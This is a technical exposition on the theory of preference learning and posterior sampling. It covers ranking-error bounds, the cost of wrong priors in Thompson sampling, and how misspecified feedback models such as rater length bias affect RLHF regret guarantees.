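Some guarantees don't need a true reward. They concern ranking error, the share of comparisons in which the learner scores the rejected response higher. *Mind the Gap* (Mohri and Zhong, 2026) analyses this error without assuming the Bradley-Terry model, and begins with a negative result. If a class of scoring functions always gives some pairs of responses nearly equal scores, as neural networks do with near-synonyms, then coming close to the lowest loss the class can reach guarantees nothing about ranking error.

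The proof uses only one pair. Suppose people always prefer $y'$ to $y$, but no function in the class can separate the two scores by more than a tiny amount. A function that scores everything zero then has a loss of $\log 2$, almost the lowest in the class, and under the paper's rule for ties it ranks the pair wrongly every time.

This seems to clash with a bound from Wills and colleagues, which holds for any predictor:

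$$\text{excess ranking error}\ \le\ \sqrt{2\times\text{excess loss}}$$

But they measure excess loss against the best predictor of any kind, while Mohri and Zhong measure it against the best in the class. For the near-synonyms, an unrestricted predictor could reach a loss of zero, so the excess is $\log 2$ and the bound is 1.18. An error rate can't exceed 1, so both results are correct, but neither is useful here. In the example with A, B and C, the excess loss is 0.21 and the bound allows an excess ranking error of 65 percentage points, while the actual excess is under 7.

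Mohri and Zhong recommend a loss with a margin, which penalises the learner unless it scores the preferred response at least $\gamma$ higher than the other. A misranked pair then has a loss of at least $\log(1+e^{\gamma})$ instead of $\log 2$, so the learner can make fewer mistakes and still have a low loss. No margin can separate responses that the network can't distinguish, so their method, SA-DPO, requires a smaller margin when the two responses are similar in meaning. On the hardest, most ambiguous comparisons in one dataset, it ranked 70% of pairs correctly, compared with 59% for DPO.

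These bounds still hold when the Bradley-Terry model is false, but they include a term for the error that no function in the class can avoid. If A, B and C are compared equally often, always predicting the majority's choice would be wrong 20% of the time. A model that gives each response a single score must misorder at least one of the three pairs, so its lowest possible error is 26.7%.

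## How much does a wrong prior cost posterior sampling?

The learners in the previous section received the same data regardless of their priors, so the data eventually outweighed any nonzero prior. Posterior sampling instead chooses its own data. If its prior makes an option look bad, it rarely tries that option and so rarely gets the evidence that would correct the prior.

In this section, only the prior is wrong. The learner's model of how the unknown rewards produce its observations is correct, and it observes rewards directly instead of inferring them from people's comparisons.

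### How posterior sampling works

The simplest setting is a bandit problem. A learner has $m$ options, called arms, each with an unknown average reward. In each of $H$ rounds it picks one arm and sees a noisy reward from that arm only. William Thompson proposed posterior sampling for such problems in 1933. Liu and Li (2015), in *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, describe each round $t$ as follows:

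1. Draw one model of the rewards, $\theta_t$, from the current posterior $p_t$.
2. Play the arm that would be best if $\theta_t$ were true.
3. Observe the reward and update the posterior by Bayes' rule.

The learner therefore plays each arm with the posterior probability that the arm is best. It explores while it is uncertain and stops exploring as the posterior concentrates.

Most of this section uses a small example simplified from one in *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (Cai, Namkoong and colleagues, 2024). A safe arm gives a reward of 1 50% of the time, and the learner knows this. A risky arm gives a reward of 1 either 75% of the time or 25% of the time, and in reality the two cases are equally likely. A learner with the right prior tries the risky arm in the first round with probability 50%. If the arm gives a reward, the learner's probability that it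 is the good kind rises to 75%, and a second reward raises it to 90%.

Now suppose the learner's prior gives the good kind a probability of only 0.1%. It tries the risky arm about once in 1,000 rounds, so in 100 rounds it will probably never try it. If the risky arm is good, the learner loses 0.25 per round, or 25 over the 100 rounds. Averaged over both cases, the loss is about 12.5.

### What "for any prior" means

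Some theorems seem to rule this out. Bubeck and Liu (2013) proved in *Prior-free and prior-dependent regret bounds for Thompson Sampling* that, for any prior over rewards between 0 and 1, posterior sampling has a Bayesian regret of at most $14\sqrt{Hm}$. For some priors, every algorithm has a Bayesian regret of at least $\sqrt{Hm}/20$, so the general upper bound can be improved only by a constant factor.

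However, the Bayesian regret here averages over the same prior that the algorithm uses, so the theorem holds for any prior, provided that prior is correct.

The proof depends on this condition. Let $v^\star(\theta)$ be the average reward of the best arm under model $\theta$, and let $v_t$ be the true average reward of the arm played in round $t$. If $\theta$ is the true model, the regret in that round splits into two parts:

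$$v^\star(\theta)-v_t=\big[v^\star(\theta)-v^\star(\theta_t)\big]+\big[v^\star(\theta_t)-v_t\big]$$

With the right prior, the true model and the drawn model have the same distribution given the data so far, so the first bracket averages to zero. The second bracket involves only the arm the learner plays, so it shrinks as the learner gathers data on that arm.

In the example with the 0.1% prior, the best arm's true reward averages 0.625, halfway between 0.75 and 0.5, while the best reward in the drawn models averages about 0.500. The first bracket is therefore 0.125 in almost every round, which accounts for the whole loss of 12.5. More data on the safe arm can't reduce it.

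The same condition applies to a recent result in reinforcement learning, where actions also change the situation the learner faces next. The learner draws one model at the start of each episode and follows the best policy for that model until the episode ends. For $K$ episodes of $H$ steps, with $S$ states and $m$ actions, Goo and Hong (2026) proved in *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* that the Bayesian regret grows as $\sqrt{SmH^3K}$ for any prior, ignoring logarithmic factors and a term that matters only when there are few episodes. This rate is minimax optimal, meaning that no algorithm can achieve a better one on the hardest problems. Earlier proofs for the unmodified algorithm either gave a weaker rate or required parts of the prior to be independent.

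Goo and Hong's theorem doesn't cover a learner whose prior differs from the real distribution of problems. Their setup draws the true environment from the prior that the algorithm starts with, and their proof uses the same cancellation as above. They do not require "guaranteed prior mass near the true model", but this doesn't make the result robust to a wrong prior. The prior is "arbitrary" in its shape, including any correlations between rewards and transitions.

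Even with the right prior, average regret can be low while regret on a few problems is very high. For example, an average regret of 5 is compatible with a regret of 5,000 on one problem in a thousand.

### Multiplying by the largest ratio

A one-line argument extends these guarantees to wrong priors. Let $P$ be the true prior and $Q$ the prior the algorithm uses. Russo and Van Roy (2013), in *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling*, note that

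$$\mathbb E_{\theta\sim P}[\text{Regret}]\ \le\ \max_\theta\frac{P(\theta)}{Q(\theta)}\ \cdot\ \mathbb E_{\theta\sim Q}[\text{Regret}]$$

Because regret is never negative, if no problem is more than ten times as common as the algorithm's prior assumes, the average regret is at most ten times what it would be if the prior were correct. This bound requires no other assumptions, so it also applies to Goo and Hong's theorem.

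In the example, the risky arm is good with probability 50% under the true prior and 0.1% under the assumed prior, so the factor is 500. The average regret over 100 rounds under the assumed prior is about 0.05. Multiplying the two gives a bound of 25, which is twice the actual loss of 12.5.

The factor of 500 is more damaging when we know only a general theorem about the regret. For two arms, Bubeck and Liu's bound falls below the trivial limit of 1 per round, and so becomes informative, after about 400 rounds. If the bound is multiplied by 500, this takes 98 million rounds.

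The factor is infinite if the assumed prior excludes something that can happen. It can also be infinite when the two priors are nearly identical. For example, if two bell curves have equal width and their centres differ by a hundredth of a standard deviation, the ratio of their densities grows without limit in one tail.

The loss can be small even when the factor is infinite. Suppose the risky arm is good in only 0.1% of real problems and the learner's prior excludes this case. The learner never finds the good arm in those problems, but its average loss over 100 rounds is 0.025. A useful bound for such cases has to measure the difference between the priors in another way.

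### A bound based on total variation

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0.001 in the case just described and about 0.004 for the two bell curves. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, used it to compare posterior sampling under the right prior with posterior sampling under a wrong one. If $R_P$ and $R_Q$ are their total expected rewards on problems drawn from the true prior $P$, then

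$$|R_P-R_Q|\ \le\ 2H^2\cdot \mathrm{TV}(P,Q)\cdot B$$

where $B$ is the largest possible gap between the average rewards of the best and worst arms. The number of arms doesn't appear, and the priors can have any form. A second version, with an extra logarithmic factor, covers bell curves and other priors with thin tails.

Because of the factor $H^2$, the bound is informative only when the distance is very small, below $1/(2H)$. With 100 rounds and rewards between 0 and 1, that threshold is 0.005, and a learner can lose at most 100. At a distance of 0.01 the bound is 200, which gives no information. At 0.001 it is 20, so the wrong prior might still reduce the total reward by a fifth of the maximum.

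#### Why the horizon is squared

The proof follows two learners, one with each prior, and bounds the probability that their histories come apart.

Both learners face the same kind of problem, so the distributions of their histories can differ only because they choose arms differently. The total difference is at most the sum, over the $H$ rounds, of the average distance between their choice probabilities given the same history. Each learner chooses using a single draw from its posterior, so that distance is no larger than the distance between the two posteriors.

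Averaged over all histories, the distance between the two learners' posteriors is at most twice the distance between their priors. This bound requires both learners to use the right feedback model. A single history can still turn similar priors into very different posteriors. In the example, if the priors for the good arm are 0.1% and 1%, three payments in a row from the risky arm raise them to 2.6% and 21%. Such histories are rare enough that the bound on the average still holds.

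Each round therefore adds at most $2\,\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$ to the probability that the histories differ, so the total probability is at most $2H\cdot\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$. If the histories differ, the loss is at most $HB$. Multiplying these two bounds gives the theorem.

Simchowitz and colleagues also proved that the dependence on the square of the number of rounds, $H$, is unavoidable in the worst case. If there are many more arms than rounds and the distance $\epsilon$ is much smaller than $1/H$, there are pairs of priors for which the loss is close to $H^2\epsilon/2$, a quarter of the upper bound. This is the loss we would expect if each round had a probability $\epsilon$ of ruining all the remaining ones. With 100 rounds and a distance of 0.001, the loss is about 5 out of 100.

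Drawing more models per round doesn't help. For a variant that draws $n$ models and plays the arm with the highest reward in any of them, the upper and lower bounds are both $n$ times as large.

#### A milder bound when there are few arms

Cai and colleagues get a much smaller penalty from a simpler comparison. Take the learner with the wrong prior as a fixed procedure. Its regret per round is between 0 and 1 on every problem, so its average over the true prior can exceed its average over the assumed prior by at most the total variation distance. They then bound that distance using KL divergence. When the arms are independent under both priors, this gives

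$$\text{regret per round}\ \le\ \sqrt{\frac{m\log m}{2H}}+\sqrt{\frac m2\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_1\,\|\,Q_1)}$$

where $P_1$ and $Q_1$ are the true and assumed priors for a single arm. The first term is a known bound for posterior sampling with the right prior. The second is the price of the wrong one, and it doesn't grow with $H$.

With two arms and 100 rounds, the first term is 8.3. A total variation distance of 0.01 adds at most 1, so the total regret is at most 9.3 out of 100. The bound of Simchowitz and colleagues was uninformative at the same distance.

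The two bounds are consistent because they measure the loss from different baselines. Simchowitz and colleagues compare against the reward posterior sampling would get with the right prior, however many arms there are. Cai and colleagues compare against a general bound that becomes useless when there are too many arms to explore. With 100 rounds, that happens at about 50 arms, and the worst cases of Simchowitz and colleagues have far more arms than rounds. A slightly wrong prior is therefore most dangerous when there are many arms and few rounds. Simchowitz and colleagues give the example of a news site that can show a new visitor only a few articles before the visitor leaves.

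### Good priors and poor priors

The bounds so far average over many problems. Liu and Li asked what happens on one particular problem, depending on how much probability the prior gave to the truth. They worked with two arms and two candidate models, one of which is true and has prior probability $p$. Up to constant factors, the worst-case regret is

$$\sqrt{H/p}\ \text{ for a poor prior (small } p),\qquad \sqrt{(1-p)H}\ \text{ for a good prior (} p \text{ near 1)}$$

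The upper bounds, unlike the matching lower bounds, assume that no single reward can change the odds between the models by more than a fixed factor.

The hard case for a poor prior looks like the safe and risky arms, except that the risky arm gives a reward with probability $\tfrac12+\Delta$ or $\tfrac12-\Delta$. A rough calculation explains the square root. Telling the two possibilities apart takes on the order of $1/\Delta^2$ tries. The learner begins by trying the risky arm once every $1/p$ rounds, so it needs about $1/(p\Delta^2)$ rounds and loses $\Delta$ in each. The total loss is therefore about $1/(p\Delta)$, but it can't exceed $H\Delta$. It is smaller when $\Delta$ is large, because the learner detects the gap quickly, and when $\Delta$ is tiny, because each round loses little. The loss is greatest when $\Delta$ is about $1/\sqrt{pH}$, where both expressions equal $\sqrt{H/p}$.

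Early successes make the tries more frequent for most learners, but an unlucky minority get stuck for a very long time. Liu and Li's proof uses the fact that the expected value of $1/p_t$, where $p_t$ is now the posterior probability of the true model, never changes. In the original example, suppose the risky arm is good and the learner gives this a probability of 1%, so that it waits 100 rounds on average for the next try. If that try succeeds, which has probability 75%, the posterior rises to 2.9% and the average wait falls to 34 rounds. If it fails, the posterior falls to 0.34% and the average wait rises to 298 rounds. The average of the two waits, $0.75\times34+0.25\times298$, is again 100.

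The worst-case rate becomes about seven times as large when $p$ falls from 50% to 1%, and it halves when $p$ rises from 96% to 99%. These results are more informative about how regret scales than about its size, because the proved lower bound for a poor prior is only about $\sqrt{H/p}/238$.

Posterior sampling isn't unusually sensitive to a wrong prior. Liu and Li compared it with EXP4, a non-Bayesian method that can start with unequal weights on its candidate models. Up to logarithmic factors, EXP4's known regret bound depends on those weights in the same way that posterior sampling's regret depends on its prior. Liu and Li suggest that posterior sampling explores too little in general, but they leave open whether a version that explores more could keep the advantage of a good prior.

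### The grain of truth

If a prior gives the true environment any positive probability, however small, a Bayesian learner should eventually approach the best policy. Defenders of imperfect priors can therefore argue that a prior needs only this "grain of truth". Simchowitz and colleagues accept this for very long horizons but object that many real tasks end too soon.

In the example, suppose the risky arm is good but the prior gives this one chance in a million. A learner that saw the risky arm's payments in every round, whichever arm it played, would typically need about 25 rounds to reach even odds, because each payment triples the odds and each failure cuts them to a third. Posterior sampling takes a million rounds on average to try the arm once, and by then it has lost 250,000. At one round per second, that first try takes about 12 days. At 20 rounds a day, roughly the pace of a person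 using a recommender, it takes 137 years. The delay is proportional to $1/p$ for posterior sampling, but only to $\log(1/p)$ for a learner that sees the risky arm's payments in every round.

Cai and colleagues constructed a case in which the delay outlasts the task, however long the task is. For a task of $H$ rounds, the assumed prior puts the probability of a good risky arm at $1/H^2$, while the true probability is one half. With a fixed number of arms, the probability that the learner ever plays a risky arm is at most of order $1/H$. With one safe and one risky arm, the average regret is about 0.125 per round for any large $H$, or about 125 over 1,000 rounds.

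This counterexample is consistent with the long-run guarantee. The guarantee applies to a fixed problem and prior as the horizon grows, whereas the counterexample gives the truth a lower prior probability for each longer horizon. With any single prior in the sequence, a learner that ran for long enough would recover. But for a system with a known lifetime, the guarantee is no help unless the prior probability of the truth is well above one over the number of rounds.

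Cai and colleagues describe the error in this prior as minimal because the KL divergence for a risky arm grows only like $\log H$, reaching about 6.2 at 1,000 rounds. But the total variation distance is nearly 0.5. The learner is almost certain of something that is false half the time, which is a large error by ordinary standards. The example proves that the harm can persist, but not that small errors cause it.

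A flat prior would avoid the problem but give up much of the benefit of having a prior. Cai and colleagues show that with the right prior, posterior sampling over $H$ rounds plays an arm less than once on average if the arm has less than a $1/H$ chance of being best. With 1,000 arms and 10,000 rounds, their general bound on regret is 0.59 per round. If the prior correctly narrows the field to 10 plausible arms, the bound falls to 0.16. Ruling out arms this way also causes the damage when the prior is wrong, because the learner collects no data on those arms.

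### Learning the prior from earlier tasks

Experimental results are mixed, which fits the theory. In *Learning Algorithms for Markovian Bandits*, Gast, Gaujal and Khun (2021) found that posterior sampling was fairly robust to the choice of prior in simulations, although it did better with a prior that matched the problem. Their runs lasted 3,000 episodes of about 100 steps each, which leaves plenty of time to correct a prior that rules nothing out.

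Simchowitz and colleagues tested much shorter tasks, with six arms and ten rounds. The true prior correlated the arms in two groups of three, so a reward from one arm gave information about the other two in its group. The wrong prior treated all six arms as independent with the same mean. Learners that estimated the prior from earlier tasks soon beat the learner with the wrong prior. A learner that estimated only the average rewards levelled off well below the learner with the true prior. One that also estimated the correlations, using 5,000 exploratory tasks, nearly matched the learner with the true prior.

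Estimating a prior as accurately as their theorem requires can take a lot of data. For arms with rewards of 0 or 1 and independent beta priors, they proved that a number of tasks proportional to $m^2\log(m)/\epsilon^2$ is enough to estimate the prior to within $\epsilon$ in total variation distance, with a given confidence. For $\epsilon=0.001$, the factor $1/\epsilon^2$ alone is a million. For correlated Gaussian priors, the required number of tasks grows with the fourth power of the number of arms.

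Cai and colleagues replace an explicit prior with a network trained on records of past arms. The network predicts each of an arm's rewards from the earlier ones and a description of the arm, such as a headline. To choose an arm, the learner fills in all the rewards it hasn't seen with the network, then plays the arm with the highest average. This is posterior sampling if the predictions are exactly right. Otherwise, the regret bound includes a penalty that depends on how much worse the network predicts than the best possible predictor. In a simulation with ten arms, a network trained on 2,500 past arms had almost the same regret as posterior sampling with the true prior.

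Developers can therefore partly test the quality of a prior before deployment, by measuring each network's prediction error on past arms held out of training and choosing the network with the lowest error. They normally can't observe the error of the best possible predictor, so they can rank the candidates but can't tell how much worse the chosen network is than that predictor.

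## How much does a wrong feedback model cost posterior sampling?

Enough evidence eventually corrects a wrong prior, as long as the prior gave the truth some probability. But if the feedback model is wrong, more comparisons can increase the posterior probability of a wrong answer, and regret can then grow in proportion to time.

Theorists have proved several guarantees for posterior sampling from comparisons, all of which assume that the learner knows how choices depend on reward. Nobody appears to have published a regret bound for a learner that is wrong about this. We therefore have to estimate how much regret such an error adds from examples and from theorems about similar problems.

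### What the guarantees assume

The learner in the previous section observed rewards directly. In a dueling bandit, the learner shows a person two options in each round and sees only which one they prefer. Regret is the reward lost on both options, either added or averaged depending on the paper.

The simplest way to adapt posterior sampling is to draw two reward functions independently from the posterior and show the person the best option under each. *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Novoseller, Wei and colleagues, 2019) does this for tasks with several steps, such as driving a simulated car up a hill. The algorithm draws two models of the environment and its rewards, computes the best policy for each and runs both, and the person says which run they prefer. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and $T$ steps in total, its Bayesian regret approaches the rate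 $S\sqrt{2AT\log A}$.

The proof uses a linear link, in which the probability of preferring one run to another is one half plus the first run's reward minus the second's. This gives valid probabilities only if no two runs differ in reward by more than one half. The proof also assumes that a run's reward is the sum of the rewards of its steps. The rate is asymptotic, so it gives no guarantee for any particular number of rounds.

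Wu and Sun (2023), in *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, allow other links and give bounds for two algorithms over a finite number of rounds. PR-LSVI fits a linear reward by maximum likelihood, adds random noise to the fit and acts on the result, so it needs no prior. PbTS is true posterior sampling. It draws one reward function and one model of the environment, finds the best policy for them, and compares a run of that policy with a run of the previous round's policy. Both algorithms ask a person for a label only when reward functions drawn from the learner's current distribution disagree enough about the two runs. If the threshold for disagreement is low enough, regret grows as $\sqrt T$ over $T$ rounds.

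Posterior sampling sometimes explores too little. *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) corrects this by adding a term to the posterior that favours models with high best-case rewards. In *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Dueling Bandits*, Li, Zhao and Gu (2024) adapted the term to comparisons, where it favours models in which some response is much better than the other option shown. With $d$ features and $T$ rounds, their regret bound is $d\sqrt T$ up to logarithmic factors, which matches the best worst-case rate any algorithm can achieve. The bound requires the learner's prior to be smooth, meaning that its log-density can't change too fast, but it doesn't require the true reward to be drawn from that prior.

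Feng and Fu (2025), in *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation*, learn action values (the total future reward to expect after each action) instead of a model of the environment. They assume realizability and a second condition called completeness, which requires that computing the values one step earlier from any candidate also gives a candidate. Their bound grows as $\sqrt T$ when the class of candidates is simple enough, but they have to enlarge the class to include every posterior average that could arise. They acknowledge that even a finite set of candidates could then have a bound proportional to $T$, because there are $2^T$ possible sequences of choices.

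| Algorithm | Regret | Link | Prior | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dueling Posterior Sampling | $S\sqrt{2AT\log A}$, Bayesian and asymptotic | Linear | Correct | Sum of step rewards |
| PR-LSVI | $\sqrt T$, worst case | Known | None | Linear in known features |
| PbTS | $\sqrt T$, Bayesian | Known | Correct | Among the candidates |
| Feel-good sampling for duels | $d\sqrt T$, in expectation | Logistic | Smooth | Linear in known features |
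| Feng and Fu's algorithm | $\sqrt T$, Bayesian | Known | Correct | Values among the candidates, plus completeness |

Theorists have therefore found ways to do without a correct prior, but every algorithm in the table needs a correct link.

### The constant for the flattest part of the curve

Even with the right link, the bounds depend on the link's smallest slope over all possible reward differences, as Zhu and colleagues' bound did. The constant $\kappa$ is one divided by that slope.

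Feng and Fu define $\kappa$ by requiring the preference curve to have a slope of at least $1/\kappa$ at every difference in total reward between $-H$ and $H$, where $H$ is the number of steps in a run and each step's reward is between 0 and 1. They give $\kappa=2$ for the logistic curve, which contradicts their definition. The logistic curve is steepest at zero, where its slope is 1/4, so $\kappa$ can't be below 4. If $H=5$, the slope falls to about 0.0066 at a difference of 5, so $\kappa$ must be at least about 150.

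Wu and Sun, from whom they take the assumption, give the correct formula:

$$\kappa = 2+e^{H}+e^{-H}$$

The value 2 appears in the same example, but for the straight-line link $(x+1)/2$, which may be the source of the mistake.

Feng and Fu's regret bound is proportional to $\kappa$, so for runs of five steps it is about 75 times as large as it would be with the stated constant. Over $T$ rounds, the bound grows as $\sqrt T$ and the largest possible regret grows as $T$, so the bound takes about 5,700 times as many rounds to become informative. For runs of ten steps, $\kappa$ is about 22,000. The theorem still holds, because it applies to any $\kappa$. Wu and Sun's PbTS bound also contains $\kappa$, while the main term for PR-LSVI grows only with $\sqrt{\kappa+B^2}$, where $B$ caps the size of the reward weights.

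Scaling the total reward of a run to lie between 0 and 1 keeps $\kappa$ small, at about 5.1. But under the logistic curve, people would then choose the best run over the worst only 73% of the time, which is implausibly low for many tasks.

### An example with length bias

Suppose a short answer is truly worth 1 more than a long one, but raters choose as if length were worth an extra 1.5. They then favor the long answer by 0.5, so under the Bradley-Terry model they pick it 62% of the time.

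The learner assumes that raters choose by the true reward. It considers two candidates. The true one says that the short answer leads by 1, which predicts that the long answer wins 27% of comparisons. The wrong one says that the long answer leads by 0.5, which predicts 62%. Each comparison of the two answers shifts the log-odds towards the wrong candidate by an average of

$$0.62\log\frac{0.62}{0.27}+0.38\log\frac{0.38}{0.73}\approx 0.27$$

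This is in nats, the units of the natural logarithm. A prior that favours the truth by a million to one has log-odds of 13.8, so about 51 comparisons overturn it. After 100 comparisons, the odds typically favour the wrong candidate by about 700,000 to one. The learner then shows the long answer almost every time and loses about 1 point per round, or 1,000 points over 1,000 rounds.

The mistake happens even though the prior was excellent and the true reward was among the candidates. Adding more candidates wouldn't help, because the wrong one already predicts people's choices perfectly. Tempering the likelihood by raising it to the power 0.1 only delays the mistake, from 51 comparisons to about 506.

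A smaller bias might cause no long-run loss. If raters gave a bonus of only 0.5 for length, the short answer would win 62% of comparisons and the best-fitting reward would still rank it first. With a full range of candidates, the long-run loss jumps from 0 to 1 point per round when the length bonus passes 1.

This may explain why Novoseller and colleagues got good results in simulations where their link was wrong. Their learner used linear regression, but some of the simulated raters chose by a logistic curve. It still did well in all three test environments and was competitive with a learner that received the actual rewards. The linear and logistic links both rise with the difference in reward and give 50% at zero, so the better run was still more likely to win any one comparison, whereas length bias can make the worse run more likely to win.

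#### Comparisons are not the same as rounds

The figure of 51 holds if every comparison is between the short and the long answer. A posterior sampler that starts at a million to one in favour of the truth will almost always draw the true candidate twice, so it compares the short answer with itself and learns nothing. It compares the two answers only about once in 500,000 rounds. A strong, correct prior therefore protects the learner for a long time, mainly by keeping it from collecting biased data.

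If the learner starts at even odds, it compares the two answers in half of its early rounds, and the posterior usually soon moves to the wrong candidate. Informative comparisons then become rare, as they do for a learner with a wrong prior. Those rare comparisons would eventually correct a wrong prior, but with a wrong feedback model they favour the wrong candidate again.

The label-saving rule in PbTS makes this permanent. Suppose the learner asks a person about the two answers only when two draws from the posterior disagree about them by more than 0.01 on average. In this example, the average disagreement falls to 0.01 once the odds reach about 300 to one, which takes about 21 informative comparisons from even odds. The learner then never asks about the two answers again.

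The feel-good term would have the opposite effect. While the learner keeps showing the long answer, the term gradually raises the probability of the true candidate, because under that candidate a much better answer is available. The learner would then occasionally try the short answer again, but most of those comparisons would count against the short answer.

### What theorists have proved about wrong feedback

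The Bayesian proofs assume that the sampled reward has the same distribution as the true reward, which requires both the prior and the feedback model to be correct. This assumption fails in the length example, where nearly every sampled reward eventually favours the long answer even though the true reward does not.

A version of Simchowitz and colleagues' argument about priors still works when the errors in the feedback model are very small. Suppose real choice probabilities never differ from the assumed ones by more than $\epsilon$. The distributions of the first $t$ choices then differ by at most $t\epsilon$ in total variation distance. If the learner can lose at most $b$ per round, the error adds at most $b\epsilon T^2/2$ to its expected regret over $T$ rounds. For 1,000 rounds, $b=1$ and $\epsilon=0.0001$, the added regret is at most 50 out of a possible 1,000. In the length example,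 $\epsilon$ is about 0.35, so by the third comparison the bound on the distance exceeds 1, the largest possible distance.

#### No algorithm can avoid the loss

Posterior sampling isn't to blame for the linear regret. Consider two possible worlds:

- The short answer is worth 1 more, and raters add 1.5 for length.
- The long answer is worth 0.5 more, and raters have no bias.

Raters make the same choices with the same probabilities in both worlds, so no algorithm can tell them apart. An algorithm that shows the short answer in a share $s$ of rounds loses an average of $1-s$ points per round if the raters are biased and $0.5s$ if they are not. The worst-case loss is smallest at $s=2/3$, where the algorithm loses a third of a point per round in either world. An algorithm needs other information about the bias to reduce this worst-case loss.

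Research on corrupted feedback reaches a similar limit. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (Di, He and Gu, 2024) lets an adversary flip $C$ of the labels. For a fixed link and up to logarithmic factors, its algorithm has a regret of at most order $d\sqrt T+dC$, which the paper proves is nearly optimal. The algorithm gives less weight to comparisons the learner is uncertain about, which limits the damage from a few false labels. In 10,000 rounds, about 100 flipped labels leave the growth rate unchanged. But all raters share the length bias, which has the effect of flipping at least 35% of the labels, so $C$ and the bound grow in proportion to $T$ and the guarantee no longer protects the learner.

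#### When the class of rewards is too small

More results exist for learners that observe rewards but whose candidates don't include the true reward function. In linear bandits, the learner models reward as a weighted sum of $d$ features. If the best such sum is wrong by up to $\epsilon$, the optimal regret after $T$ rounds is of order $d\sqrt T+\epsilon\sqrt d\,T$. Foster, Gentile and colleagues achieved this rate with an algorithm that doesn't need $\epsilon$ as an input. The second term grows linearly with $T$, but slowly if $\epsilon$ is small.

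Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, extended this kind of result to the KL-penalised objective of RLHF. Their algorithm adds a bonus to the estimated reward of uncertain responses. If the best of $N$ candidates is wrong by at most $\zeta$ on any response, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the regret is at most of order

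$$\frac1\beta\left[d\,\log\frac{NT}{\delta}+T\zeta^2\right]$$

Here $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty, and $d$ is the eluder dimension, which measures how often candidates that match on past data can still differ on new data. With $\zeta=0.1$, the second term is about 0.01 per round for $\beta=1$ and 0.1 per round for $\beta=0.1$, up to a constant. The same error does more harm under a weaker penalty because the policy responds more strongly to differences in estimated reward.

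The theorem assumes that observed rewards are correct on average, so it doesn't cover biased raters. Hong and colleagues list preference feedback as future work.

#### Posterior sampling with no true candidate

Dai, Chen and Qian (2026) come closest to addressing this question in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, though their learner also observes rewards. They fully classify how posterior sampling behaves with two arms and two candidate models, neither of which has to be correct.

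For example, suppose one model says that the left arm pays 1 on average and the right arm 0, and the other model says the reverse. The noise is Gaussian with the same known spread throughout, so rewards from an arm favour whichever model's prediction is closer to that arm's true average. The models disagree about which arm is best, which leaves three cases:

| True averages (left, right) | What the data favour | Long-run result |
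| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7, 0.3 | The same model, whichever arm the learner plays | The posterior settles on that model |
| 0.7, 0.8 | The model that recommends the arm being played | The posterior settles on one model, and chance decides which |
| 0.2, 0.3 | The model that recommends the other arm | The posterior fluctuates forever |

With averages of 0.7 and 0.8, the learner may settle on the left arm and lose 0.1 in nearly every round. With 0.2 and 0.3, it keeps returning to the left arm and loses 0.1 each time. Regret grows in proportion to time in both cases. The length example resembles the top row in that every comparison of the two answers favours the same candidate on average. In the length example, however, that candidate recommends the worse answer.

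More data doesn't necessarily remove the penalty for a wrong model. *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (2025) analyses a version of Cai and colleagues' network-based method for choices that depend on context. In that analysis, the penalty per round for prediction errors stays the same however long the task lasts. This result, too, is for observed rewards.

### Greedy sampling needs the same assumptions

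Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) show in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that a learner may not need posterior sampling if the KL penalty is strong. In each round of the procedure they analyse, the learner fits a model to all past comparisons by maximum likelihood and computes the best KL-penalised policy for that fit. It draws one response from this policy and the other from the reference policy, and a person compares them.

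This works because the penalty keeps the policy random. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best penalised policy changes the probability of any response by a factor of at most $e^{1/\beta}$ relative to the reference policy. So the learner keeps seeing, and getting information about, the responses that the reference policy produces.

Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, sharpened the bound for this procedure. Under the Bradley-Terry model, with $N$ candidate rewards and probability at least $1-\delta$, the regret is at most of order

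$$\frac1\beta\,e^{2/\beta}\,\log T\,\log\frac{NT}{\delta}$$

The proof bounds the regret in each round by the average squared error of the fit, divided by $\beta$. The fit's total squared error over past rounds stays small, and the probabilities that any two policies assign to the same response differ by at most a factor of $e^{2/\beta}$. The error in round $t$ is therefore at most about $e^{2/\beta}/t$, and summing $1/t$ over all rounds gives $\log T$. Wu and colleagues' earlier bound had the eluder dimension in place of $\log T$.

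The factor $e^{2/\beta}$ is 7.4 for $\beta=1$ and about 485 million for $\beta=0.1$. Wang and colleagues also ran a small simulation with three actions and observed rewards. Greedy sampling did better than an algorithm with an exploration bonus when the penalty was strong or moderate, and worse when the penalty was weak.

Neither paper needs a correct prior, but both assume realizability. Their Bradley-Terry results also assume the logistic link and rewards between 0 and 1. In the length example, the fitted reward for the long answer converges to 0.5 above the reward for the other answer. If the reference policy gives both answers equal probability, the learner then loses about 0.27 per round on the KL-penalised objective for $\beta=1$ and 0.99 for $\beta=0.1$, so regret grows in proportion to $T$ instead of $\log T$.

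Both papers also have a version that replaces the link and the reward with a preference model, as Munos and colleagues suggested. The goal is then a policy that does well against any rival when people choose between their answers, with KL penalties on both policies. Realizability now means that the candidates include the true choice probabilities. This removes errors in the shape of the link but not the length bias. The ideal policy under this goal shows the long answer 53% of the time for $\beta=1$ and 77% for $\beta=0.1$. The learner can have almost no regret while mostly showing the worse answer, because regret is measured here by raters' choices, which include their bias.

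### A learner that chooses its own comparisons

An online learner changes which pairs people compare as it learns, so when the feedback model is wrong, its best-fitting reward can keep moving.

In the earlier example with A, B and C, suppose the current policy generates both responses in each comparison and almost always produces A. C then has the highest fitted reward, because it beats A 60% of the time. If the policy moves to C, B ranks first, because it beats C 90% of the time. If the policy then moves to B, A ranks first again, because it beats B 90% of the time. A learner that refits its reward to fresh comparisons after each move could repeat this cycle forever.

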